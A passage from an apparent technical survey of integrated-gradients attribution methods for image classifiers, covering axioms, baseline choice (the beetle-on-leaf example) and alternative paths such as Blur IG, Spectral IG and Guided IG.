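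Let f = x₁x₂², with baseline (0, 0) and target (1, 1). On the straight line, both inputs equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages ⅓, and the slope for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages ⅔. Each input moves by 1, so IG attributes ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂. Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from 0 to 1. As with x₁x₂, the input that switches last gets the whole 1, so each input averages ½.

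IG averages slopes over faded images, where every input is partly present. Baseline Shapley averages jumps between images where each input is either fully present or fully absent. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that, geometrically, Shapley values of this kind depend only on the corners of the cube. x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ have the same values at all four corners, so Baseline Shapley cannot distinguish them. IG can, because x₂² rises more slowly than x₂ at first and more steeply later, when x₁, which multiplies the slope, is larger.

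Both methods can claim axioms, and mostly the same ones. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) gives lists for the two methods that match except in one entry. IG has proportionality. Baseline Shapley has demand monotonicity, which means that if raising an input never lowers the score, a higher value of that input never gets a smaller attribution. Each method fails the other's axiom:

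| Function and target (baseline 0) | IG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at (1, 3) | ¼, ¾ | ½, ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂), at (0.4, 0.5) | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| min(x₁, x₂), at (0.6, 0.5) | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the first row, Baseline Shapley's attributions don't reflect that x₂ is three times as large as x₁. In the other two rows, x₁ loses all its credit under IG when it rises from 0.4 to 0.6, because IG credits only the smaller input, which limits the score. Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar example in 2017 and called the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

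Image encoding gives another reason not to treat the straight line as inevitable. Affine scale invariance covers changes of unit, but image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale. Suppose a file stores the square of the second input, u = x₂², and the classifier is adjusted to match. The function becomes x₁u, and IG now gives ½ and ½, although the picture and the classifier's behaviour are unchanged. The result changes because a line that is straight on one brightness scale is curved on the other. Baseline Shapley gives ½ and ½ on both scales because re-encoding does not move the corners.

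### A family of methods between the two

Exact Baseline Shapley is infeasible to compute for images, because even a 28 × 28 picture has about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ pixel orders. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) proposes a compromise that switches the inputs in groups of m and applies IG within each group. With three pixels, m = 2 and the order 2, 3, 1, for example, pixels 2 and 3 fade in together along a straight line while pixel 1 stays at its baseline value, and then pixel 1 fades in alone. The method averages the results over all orders. It equals Baseline Shapley when m = 1 and IG when m is the number of inputs.

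Schut and colleagues prove that every group size satisfies the same eight axioms. These are the five defined at the start of this section, plus completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. The eight axioms cannot single out IG, because they also hold for Baseline Shapley and everything in between. To get the straight line, one has to add a condition such as proportionality or require a single path, and the best argument for a single path is that it takes less computation.

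In practice, the method samples random orders. The resulting maps closely resemble sampled Baseline Shapley maps on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and ImageNet, and take orders of magnitude less time to compute. The method also had a better deletion score than all nine configurations of existing methods on each of the three networks tested. However, a deletion test uses partly replaced images much like those that Baseline Shapley averages over, so the test may favour methods of this type.

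Schut and colleagues also say that nobody has proved that IG's axioms still hold for two popular ways of cleaning up its noisy maps: XRAI, which scores regions instead of pixels, and Guided IG combined with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. The axioms may still hold, but there is reason to doubt linearity for Guided IG. Its path depends on the classifier, so two networks and their sum will generally get three different paths.

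### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

A method can satisfy axioms without answering a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that the output of a complete and linear method can be worthless for questions about how a model behaves near the target. Such questions include whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the model responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

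A user can't always tell from an attribution that satisfies completeness whether increasing an input would raise or lower the score. Consider two models with a single input x, and let the baseline be 0 and the target 1. One model is f(x) = x. The other, g, rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with slope −1 and equals 1 at the target. Both scores rise by 1 between baseline and target, so completeness forces an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9.

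The general theorem covers any two candidate behaviours near the target and any rule that uses the attribution to choose between them. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when the model has one behaviour, plus its worst-case chance of being right when the model has the other, is at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves. Linearity extends the one-input argument to many inputs, because in a sum of one-input functions each input gets the attribution of its own function.

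The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its target value, and the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the target with a piecewise linear continuation elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and IG gives the right answer.

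These are worst-case results, and trained networks may not behave like the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and changed inputs by up to 10% of their range. IG and SHAP (a widely used approximation of Shapley values) came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tables, the plain gradient and other local methods did much better. On images, however, every method was close to guessing, including the gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness. The image results therefore don't show that completeness and linearity are to blame. They may mostly reflect how hard it is to predict the effect of one pixel.

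Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output varies at a limited rate, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would guarantee an over 90% chance of detecting a response, with no false alarms. This takes far more computation than one IG map.

The theorem limits the conclusions that a user can draw from complete and linear attribution methods, such as IG and Baseline Shapley. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but IG and Baseline Shapley satisfy both completeness and linearity. Schut and colleagues give a more relevant reply. Their own method is complete and linear and still does well on deletion tests, so they argue that the two axioms don't limit performance on every task. This is compatible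 with the theorem, which is about small changes near the target, whereas a deletion test replaces pixels outright.

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and one might want attributions to depend only on the weights that apply in the target's region. In a related result from 2019, Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret proved that no complete method can guarantee this. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) gets around this result by choosing a baseline in the same linear region as the target.

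The proposed solution, a baseline close to the target, helps with questions about small changes but brings back the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve. Let f = 2x₁ + 10 × min(x₂, 0.1), with target (0.8, 0.8), where the slopes are 2 and 0. With a black baseline, IG gives 1.6 and 1. With the baseline (0.6, 0.6), which lies in the same region as the target, it gives 0.4 and 0. The attributions now follow the local weights, but x₂ gets no credit, just as under the plain gradient.

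## What the baseline stands for

In the last example, moving the baseline from black to a point near the target reduced x₂'s attribution to zero. Completeness holds for both baselines, so a user needs another criterion to choose between them. The usual one is missingness, which means that the baseline should represent the absence of the features in the target.

Missingness has a clear meaning in the economic games behind IG, where a participant is either in a coalition or out of it. A pixel can't be left out in this way, because the classifier needs a number in each of its 150,528 inputs, and every number represents some colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example of the same problem, a model that predicts a patient's risk partly from blood sugar. A blood sugar of 0 is a fatal value rather than a missing one, but with a baseline of all zeros,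 blood sugar would get zero attribution for a patient whose level was 0.

### A black beetle on a pale leaf

When the baseline is black, integrated gradients (IG) assigns exactly 0 to every black pixel of a black beetle, even if the classifier relies only on those pixels. Nearly black pixels also tend to get little attribution, since a pixel of brightness 0.02 needs an average slope 40 times as steep as a pixel of brightness 0.8 to get the same attribution.

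A classifier with two pixels shows where the credit goes instead. Let b be the brightness of a beetle pixel and l the brightness of a leaf pixel, and let the logit be f = l − b, so that the classifier responds to a dark shape on a light ground. In the target, b = 0 and l = 0.9, which gives f = 0.9. IG divides this score as follows:

| Baseline | b, l in the baseline | f(x′) | Share of beetle | Share of leaf |
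|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Leaf-coloured | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| White | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Most distant image | 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The four uniform baselines all score 0, so they follow Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to pick a baseline with a score near zero, but the beetle's share of the attribution ranges from zero to more than 100%. The rows differ because they make different comparisons. With a black baseline, the map shows which pixels had to brighten before the classifier could find a beetle in a dark frame, and the beetle's own pixels did not have to. With a leaf-coloured baseline, it shows how much of the score comes from having a beetle in that spot instead of more leaf.

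Changing the baseline's colour only changes which pixels receive little or no attribution. A leaf-coloured baseline suits this photograph, but it would give a green beetle almost no attribution, and a mid-grey baseline would do the same to an elephant.

### Most distant image, blur and noise

The most distant image, in the last row of the table, sets each value to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from the target's value. Every value then changes by at least half the brightness range, so no pixel disappears from the map for lack of change. However, the baseline in the example resembles a negative of the photograph, with a white beetle on a black leaf, and the shape is easy to recognise. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that an image with this much information about the target is a poor stand-in for missing information.

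A blurred copy of the target looks more like missing information to a person, and using it as the baseline compares the photograph with its coarse layout. It works badly for large smooth objects. If the beetle is much wider than the blur, a pixel in the middle of its back might go from 0 to only 0.02 in the blurred copy, while a pixel at the rim goes to 0.45. With a slope of −1 for both, their attributions are 0.02 and 0.45, so the map shows an outline. Blur also fails when it doesn't lower the classifier's confidence. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *UNI*, note that classifiers whose training included blurred or slightly noisy pictures can be at least as confident about such a baseline as about the target. The attributions then sum to about zero or less.

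Uniform noise gives each baseline value a random brightness between 0 and 1, so the map compares the photograph with static. About one in twenty of the baseline values at the beetle's pixels will fall within 0.05 of black, and the beetle's values there get almost no attribution, which leaves random holes in the map. Gaussian noise can instead be added to the target's own values, which compares the photograph with grainier versions of itself. For a linear score such as l − b, the noise cancels over many draws and both pixels' attributions average 0. Software usually clips the noisy values to the valid range, though, so a black pixel can only get brighter, and the beetle's credit then comes from the clipping.

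### Averages over many baselines

The obvious repair for random holes is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues introduced, draws each baseline x′ from a distribution D, draws a position α on the straight line to the target, and averages the result:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))], with x′ from D and α uniform between 0 and 1

The baseline images are drawn from a set D, usually the training set. The attributions sum to f(x), the classifier's score for image x, minus the average score over D, so the map explains why x scores differently from a typical training image.

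Expected Gradients needs only one gradient per draw, but the draws vary a lot. In the saturation example with the target at 2, if D contains the baselines 0 and 1.5 in equal numbers, their IG values are 1 and 0, so the correct average is 0.5. A draw with baseline 0 and α = 0.25 has slope 1 and contributes 2 × 1 = 2. A draw with the same baseline and α = 0.75 falls in the flat region and contributes 0, as does every draw with baseline 1.5, so no single draw is close to 0.5. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* confirms that Expected Gradients converges more slowly than IG for the same number of samples, and leaves it to the user to decide whether avoiding colour blindness justifies the slower convergence.

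Averaging over baselines does not entirely avoid the problem of pixels getting no credit because they match the baseline. If the score is linear with slope wᵢ, the formula reduces to wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average of xᵢ′ over D, so a pixel that matches the average gets 0. For the beetle and the leaf, averaging over uniform noise gives 0.5 and 0.4, the same as a single mid-grey baseline. A pixel of average brightness can get credit only if the score is nonlinear.

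Averaging over training images also makes the attributions depend on the training set's class balance. Suppose 90% of the training images belong to the explained class and score 0.95, and the rest score 0.05. The average is 0.86, so the pixel attributions for an image that scores 0.95 sum to only 0.09, and evidence common to the class mostly drops out. Many medical datasets have this problem, but ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, doesn't. On ImageNet, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues find in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of the background. One likely reason is that a pale leaf in the background differs from what most training images show in the same place, so its pixel values change a lot along the path.

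The article on baselines also connects this averaging to SmoothGrad, which closely resembles Expected Gradients with Gaussian baselines when it multiplies gradients by the image. SmoothGrad differs in that it takes the gradient only at the noisy end of the path and multiplies it by the noisy image instead of by the noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and independent noise destroys that similarity. The article suggests that the averaged maps look smooth because the classifier can then no longer rely on one pixel out of a group.

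### What the 2020 tests could not settle

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested these options on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The first test replaced the pixels that each map ranked highest with either a mean value or their blurred versions, and tracked the drop in the correct class's logit. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blur baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them. A second test masked a box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about the same on this test and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because the object is usually in the middle of the image.

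The good result for blur shows the main difficulty with removal tests. A test has to replace the removed pixels with something, and a baseline that represents missing pixels in the same way may have an advantage. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would win if the test filled in uniform noise, but does not try it. It also does not vary the width of the blur or the strength of the Gaussian noise, and it uses 500 samples for every method although single-colour baselines need fewer. The logit may also fall because the altered picture looks unnatural, not because evidence was lost. The same doubt applies to IG, because its path includes half-faded photographs, which the classifier never saw in training.

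Judging the maps by eye doesn't show which baseline is best either. The article describes a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the label. A network trained on it reached over 99% accuracy, and removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, but a blurred edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, outlined the digits nicely, so someone judging by appearance would have picked the edge detector. The article doesn't name a best baseline.

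### Baselines defined by the classifier's output

Several later methods define absence by how the classifier responds rather than by what an empty picture looks like. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) asks why a model gives a particular output instead of its unconditional prediction, which is roughly what one would predict without knowing the input. Hentschel argues that the natural reference for this question is a localised part of the observed data, whereas common practice uses the full training sample, a random subset or a few cluster centres because they are convenient or look representative.

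The beetle example shows why the data are needed. Suppose the neutral output is 0. Black, grey and white images all produce that output, but as baselines they give the beetle attributions of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. Fixing the baseline's output fixes the total of the attributions but not how that total is divided among the pixels, so any method that chooses a baseline by its output needs a second rule to pick one image, or one set of images, from all those with the right output.

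UNI's second rule is closeness to the target. Choi and colleagues build the baseline in three steps:

1. Change the classifier's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the target. This "unlearned" copy is less sure of the class.
2. Search for a small change to the target image that makes the original classifier respond as the unlearned copy responds to the unchanged target. The search takes ten steps and fixes the total length of the change (the square root of the summed squares) at 0.25.
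3. Use the changed image as the baseline and compute IG with the original weights, in 15 steps.

The length of 0.25 is a consequential outside assumption, although Choi and colleagues claim that their approach removes all such assumptions and leaves only the model's own biases. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change spreads evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, each value moves by about 0.0006, a sixth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Choi and colleagues also say that the baseline can erase salient features, but at this length it could do so only for the classifier, because a person would see no difference between the two images.

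UNI also stays close to the plain gradient. Where the score is nearly linear, the change of fixed length that lowers it most is directly opposite the gradient, so each value moves in proportion to its slope. Multiplying that change by the slope gives an attribution roughly proportional to the squared gradient. For the beetle and the leaf, whose slopes are −1 and 1, both shares would be about 0.18. This improves on the black baseline because neither pixel is invisible, but the map now shows which tiny edits would hurt the classification most and gives little information about what a beetle contributes.

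Choi and colleagues tested UNI on six ImageNet networks. One measure was the correlation between the summed attributions of random subsets of pixels and the fall in the score when those pixels are replaced. UNI got 0.12 on ResNet-18 against 0.06 for IG, and 0.15 against 0.10 on the transformer ViT-B/16. On ConvNeXt-Tiny it got 0.16, below Guided IG's 0.18. All of these correlations are weak. After an attack that altered the image to disturb the attribution map without changing the predicted class, UNI kept 40.7% of its top 1,000 pixels on ViT-B/16 and IG kept 17.1%. (The preprint gives identical robustness figures for ResNet-18 and Swin-T, probably a copying error.) The score also rose more steadily along UNI's path, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on ResNet-18 against 0.69 for IG. This result is less impressive than it looks because UNI constructs a nearby image with a lower score and then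 follows a path back to the original.

Akhtar and Jalwana want almost the opposite: a baseline that leaves the classifier's output nearly unchanged while every pixel value differs from the target's by at least a set amount. They aim to keep the baseline and target in the same linear region and still avoid blind spots. But by completeness, the attributions then sum to nearly zero. In the example, the baseline b = 0.1, l = 1 gives the same output as the target, f = 0.9, and IG from this baseline attributes 0.1 to the beetle and −0.1 to the leaf. These attributions correctly reflect the classifier's local weights, but they are no longer shares of the evidence for "beetle".

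### References from the target's neighbourhood

Local Path Integration has the same aim and uses real images. Yang and colleagues run the whole training set through the classifier, group the images by their logits (into nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34), and pick representative images within each cluster. To explain a target image, the method finds its cluster and applies the Expected Gradients formula to 20 of that cluster's representatives, giving more weight to those that represent more images. The map compares the target with other images that have similar logits.

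The clusters are only loosely local. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so each of the seven clusters holds over 180,000 images on average, from many different classes. They are far broader than the linear regions that motivated the method, as Yang and colleagues partly concede when they call the clusters an approximation.

The comparison used the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and about the same number of gradients for each path method. AGI, one of the competing methods, starts its path at an altered image that the classifier assigns to another class.

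| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

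(Higher is better for insertion, lower for deletion.)

The most informative comparison for Yang and colleagues' method is with Expected Gradients, because the two differ almost only in where the references come from. Choosing references locally helps modestly, improving insertion by 0.044 and 0.021 and deletion by 0.005 and 0.002. Replacing the single black image with training images makes a larger difference on ResNet-34, where IG's deletion score is worse than that of a random ranking. The plain gradient, which has no reference image, clearly beats Yang and colleagues' method on ResNet-34 deletion, contrary to their claim that it consistently outperforms all the related methods.

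### Opposite-class baselines for tissue slides

In medicine, the user often has a specific comparison in mind, such as diseased against healthy tissue. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) therefore look for baselines with a medical meaning. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) do the same for whole-slide images. These microscope scans are so large that software first cuts them into patches and turns each patch into a list of features. A zero vector may mean something unintended in such a feature space, and they found that the dataset average leans towards the dominant class. To explain a slide with a tumour, they instead draw baseline patches from 30 tumour-free slides.

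Contrastive Integrated Gradients also changes the quantity that the method integrates. With g for the full list of logits, it follows the squared distance between the logits on the path and the logits at the baseline:

CIGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂/∂xᵢ ‖g(x′ + α(x − x′)) − g(x′)‖² dα

The attributions sum to ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖². If the tumour logit goes from 0 to 3 and the healthy logit from 0 to −1, the total is 9 + 1 = 10. For a linear network, a feature's attribution is the sum, over the classes, of its IG value for each class's logit times the change in that logit. A feature therefore scores high if it helped move the logits in the direction they changed. But the total would also be 10 if both changes had the opposite sign, so it doesn't show which class gained. The method also violates linearity, since doubling all the logits quadruples the attributions. Vu and colleagues say that the method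 satisfies the axioms of integrated attribution, but they argue only for completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance.

The main test of the new method fills a slide with patches from the opposite class, swaps in the slide's own patches in order of attribution, and records how early the prediction becomes correct. On breast cancer slides from CAMELYON16, with the standard slide classifier CLAM, the area under the curve was 0.950 for the new method, 0.891 for IG, 0.893 for the plain gradient and 0.356 for a random ranking. With a simpler classifier, the new method scored only slightly higher than IG, 0.965 to 0.962. The largest gain was on one type of lung cancer, 0.603 against 0.396 with CLAM. On the other type, Walker and colleagues' method scored higher than the new method with the simpler classifier, 0.302 to 0.281.

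We can learn very little about the opposite-class baseline from these results, because Vu and colleagues used it for all the IG-type methods. The gains come from the squared distance. The closest thing to a test of the baseline is the comparison of IG with the plain gradient, which uses no baseline, and the two are almost tied on CAMELYON16 for both classifiers. The evaluation also starts from opposite-class patches, so a comparison with other baselines would have been circular in the same way as the blur test of 2020.

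### Is there a right baseline?

Choi and colleagues think that a good baseline is featureless and specific to the task, the model and the image. On this view, each photograph has a right baseline, and black or blurred images are bad guesses at it. This assumes that "featureless" has one meaning for a given classifier, and that some rule picks out a single image or distribution with that property. The beetle table shows that a low score isn't enough. One could instead take the nearest image to the target with a score of 0. That image has b = l = 0.45 and gives the beetle and the leaf 0.45 each. But which image is nearest depends on how the file encodes brightness, which has nothing to do with the classifier or the beetle, so someone who believes in a right baseline also has to defend a measure of distance.

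The alternative is to treat each baseline as half of a contrastive question, which asks why the classifier gives this score to the target and that score to x′. All five rows of the beetle table are then correct answers to different questions. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) lends this some support by identifying a baseline for plain gradient methods too, so the choice of baseline remains even without IG. Hentschel's position combines parts of both views, since the proposed reference is canonical, but only once the user has fixed the question.

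The contrastive view assumes that users know what they want to compare with and that an image can express it. "Why a beetle and not a ladybird?" is a clear question, but in a photograph of a ladybird the insect will be in a different place and at a different size, so the pixel differences reflect the camera's position as well as the species. The view also makes it easy to excuse a bad map by finding some question that it answers. Stating the question before computing the map largely prevents this.

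The contrastive view still fits the evidence better. No baseline has won across tests, and the tests themselves assume a definition of "missing". But some baselines suit a particular user's question better than others. Someone who wants to know which pixels show the beetle is comparing the photograph with one of the same leaf without the beetle. For that question, black is the wrong baseline, and the same photograph with the beetle painted over in leaf colour is close to the right one. When no such image is available, a second run with a white baseline is a quick check. If a dark region is blank against black but strong against white, the black baseline caused the blankness, which therefore doesn't show whether the classifier uses the region.

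## Paths ordered by image detail or guided by the classifier

A better baseline changes the comparison behind an IG map, but maps of photographs often look speckled whichever baseline the user picks, with bright dots on both the object and the background. Several methods take a different path from the baseline to the input, on the premise that the straight line causes the speckling.

### Why the straight line gives speckled maps

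In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues tracked the gradient along the line from a black image to a photograph. The class score hardly changed after α = 0.3, but the gradients stayed large to the end. This can happen because large contributions of opposite sign cancel in the total. Suppose two background pixels of brightness 1 have gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 from α = 0.3 onwards. Each brightens by 0.7 over this stretch, so their attributions are +0.07 and −0.07. Both pixels appear as dots on the map, even though together they don't change the score.

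Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line tend to resemble each other, so these contributions build up as dots. They would average out if each pixel's gradient kept changing sign along the line.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for the erratic gradients. The straight line brings in all detail at the same rate. At α = 0.1, the dog's outline, every hair and the camera's noise all appear at a tenth of their full strength. Networks are very sensitive to fine patterns, so the gradient may respond to the hair and noise before the dog is recognisable.

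Speckle isn't always a mistake, though. Take an object pixel s and a background pixel n, with

f = s + 4ns(1 − s)

and let both go from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the target. When s is 0 or 1, n has no effect on the score. In between it does, with a slope of 4s(1 − s). This slope averages ⅔ on the straight line, so IG gives ⅔ to the background pixel and only ⅓ to the object pixel. IG is right about the line, since the classifier really does respond to n in half-faded images. Someone who only cares about complete photographs would still prefer a path that avoids this effect.

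### From blurred to sharp

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, begins with a very blurred copy of the target and gradually sharpens it. Write L(t) for the target after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The number t sets the width of the blur. The attribution is the usual path integral, taken from wide blur to none:

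BlurIGᵢ = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(L(t)) × dLᵢ/dt dt, from t = ∞ to t = 0

The blur method fixes the type of baseline but leaves the user to choose the maximum blur, so Xu and colleagues' claim that it removes the need for a baseline is not quite accurate. Kapishnikov and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both use a maximum standard deviation of 35 pixels. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the score of the most blurred copy.

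The rate dLᵢ/dt explains what the maps look like. It equals a quarter of the Laplacian, which on a pixel grid is roughly the sum of the four neighbouring values minus four times the pixel's own value. The Laplacian is 3.6 for a black pixel with four neighbours of brightness 0.9, and 0 for a pixel in the middle of a black patch. A pixel therefore receives credit only at levels of blur where it differs from its surroundings, so large smooth objects appear mainly as outlines, as they do with a blurred baseline. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards shape, whereas IG is biased towards colour. Kim and colleagues likewise find that edges dominate the maps.

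The case for blur rests on the axiom that as the blur widens, no bright spot may get brighter and no dark spot darker, so the path only removes features. Among blurs that treat all positions, directions and scales alike, only the Gaussian satisfies this axiom. Fading towards random noise, by contrast, can create spots that weren't in the photograph. But the axiom applies only to the image, and the classifier may still detect something new in a blurred version. On the path from a blurred lemon to a sharp one, the most common label just before "lemon" was "ping-pong ball".

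Blur IG satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance because its path depends only on the target. Xu and colleagues deliberately give up symmetry preservation, since that property does not account for where pixels are. Affine scale invariance holds only if all pixels are rescaled in the same way, because changing the unit of a single pixel alters how it mixes with its neighbours, and so alters the path.

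The main experiment measured how well maps ranked the pixels inside human annotations above those outside, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | ImageNet (9,684 images) | Retinas (141 images) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.818 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 |

Blur IG leads the better IG variant by 0.009 on ImageNet and 0.003 on retinal images, but IG does better on the retinal images by a second measure, the F1 score. These numbers measure agreement with human annotations, and a classifier may use something outside the annotated region.

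Xu and colleagues also ran a smaller check that does involve the classifier. For an image of a carton of eggnog, Blur IG highlighted the label on the packaging, while Grad-CAM and IG highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports Blur IG's attribution.

Unlike a straight-line path, Blur IG can also show how coarse the evidence is, because its integral can be split into ranges of blur. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution came from blur with a standard deviation between 6 and 3. For a Maltese dog, most came from between 3 and 0, presumably because dog breeds differ in fine detail.

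Singhi and Kumari found that the image changes little for most of this path and sharpens mainly in the last 10% of the steps, so equal steps suit it poorly. In their rerun on ten ImageNet networks, Blur IG's insertion score was better than IG's on four and worse on six. It scored 0.256 on VGG19 but 0.039 on the very similar VGG16, so a result from a single network is weak evidence.

### From strong patterns to weak ones

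Spectral IG also tries to introduce coarse structure first, but it can start from any baseline. It begins with the difference Δ = x − x′, one colour at a time, and treats it as a table of numbers with a row for each row of pixels. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes such a table as a sum of simple patterns:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ multiplies one column of numbers by one row of numbers. The singular value σᵢ gives its strength, and the strongest pattern comes first. Spectral IG fades in each pattern over its own stretch of the path, which starts at sᵢ and ends at eᵢ:

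sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

eᵢ = sᵢ + ω

The overlap parameter ω sets the length of every stretch. At ω = 1, all patterns start at 0 and end at 1, which gives IG's straight-line path. As ω approaches 0, the patterns appear one after another. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4.

For example, a 2 × 2 picture might have brightness 0.75 and 0.25 in the top row and 0.25 and 0.75 in the bottom row, with a black baseline. Its first pattern is a uniform 0.5, with σ₁ = 1. The second adds 0.25 on one diagonal and subtracts 0.25 on the other, with σ₂ = 0.5. With ω = 0.4, the first pattern fades in between 0 and 0.4, and the second between 0.3 and 0.7.

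| Position α | First pattern | Second pattern | Top-left pixel | Top-right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In a photograph, the order may be looser than "coarse to fine" suggests. If σ₂ is a fifth of σ₁, the second pattern starts at 0.48 and the weakest at 0.6, so the patterns after the first arrive largely together. That ratio is plausible with a black baseline because the first pattern carries most of the overall brightness.

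Kim and colleagues justify the order with a theorem. For any k, the first k patterns approximate Δ with the smallest squared error possible for k such patterns. This holds exactly for the path that adds the patterns one after another, whereas ω = 0.4 gives a smoothed version of that path. The theorem doesn't involve the classifier, and Kim and colleagues say that it justifies how they build the path but doesn't imply that the attributions are faithful. They also point out that SVD ranks patterns by strength rather than fineness, although the two orders roughly agree in natural images.

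Spectral IG satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance, but it violates non-decreasing positivity, so their claim that it keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees goes too far. Its path isn't monotone, since the top-right pixel in the table rises to 0.44 and then falls back to 0.25. Call the top-left pixel a and the top-right pixel b, and let the score be f = b × ReLU(a − 0.6). Raising either pixel never lowers f, yet b gets an attribution of about −0.01, because b only affects f once a has passed 0.6, and by then b is falling. Blur IG has the same weakness, since blurring a black dot inside a white ring on a black background first brightens the dot and then darkens it.

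Symmetry preservation is also weaker than in IG, whose rule covers any two interchangeable pixels, wherever they are. Kim and colleagues prove only that if flipping or rotating the image never changes the score, the attribution map flips or rotates with it.

In the main test, each method's score was its insertion area minus its deletion area. A random ranking scores about 0. On ImageNet with ResNet18, Spectral IG got 0.342, Blur IG 0.312 and IG 0.159. Spectral IG took only 16% longer than IG.

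A second experiment shows that much of this gain depends on the baseline. On 500 photographs, Spectral IG beat IG by 0.345 to 0.156 with a black baseline, but only by 0.314 to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the target. A spectral path seems to help more when the baseline is poor. The result also depends on ω. On pet photographs with ResNet18, raising ω from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.363. Kim and colleagues say this happens because the path becomes more like IG's, but the score fell below IG's own 0.379.

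### Moving the least sensitive pixels first

Spectral IG and Blur IG never consult the classifier when they choose a path. Guided IG does so at every step:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their target values, pick the 10% whose slopes are closest to zero.
3. Move only these pixels towards the target, and add slope times movement to their attributions.
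4. Compute the gradient again, and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally minimise the total of |slope × movement| over all pixels and the whole path. That would require knowing the classifier's output everywhere, so they use this greedy rule instead. Because each step depends on the previous gradient, the steps for one image can't run in parallel, unlike those of IG.

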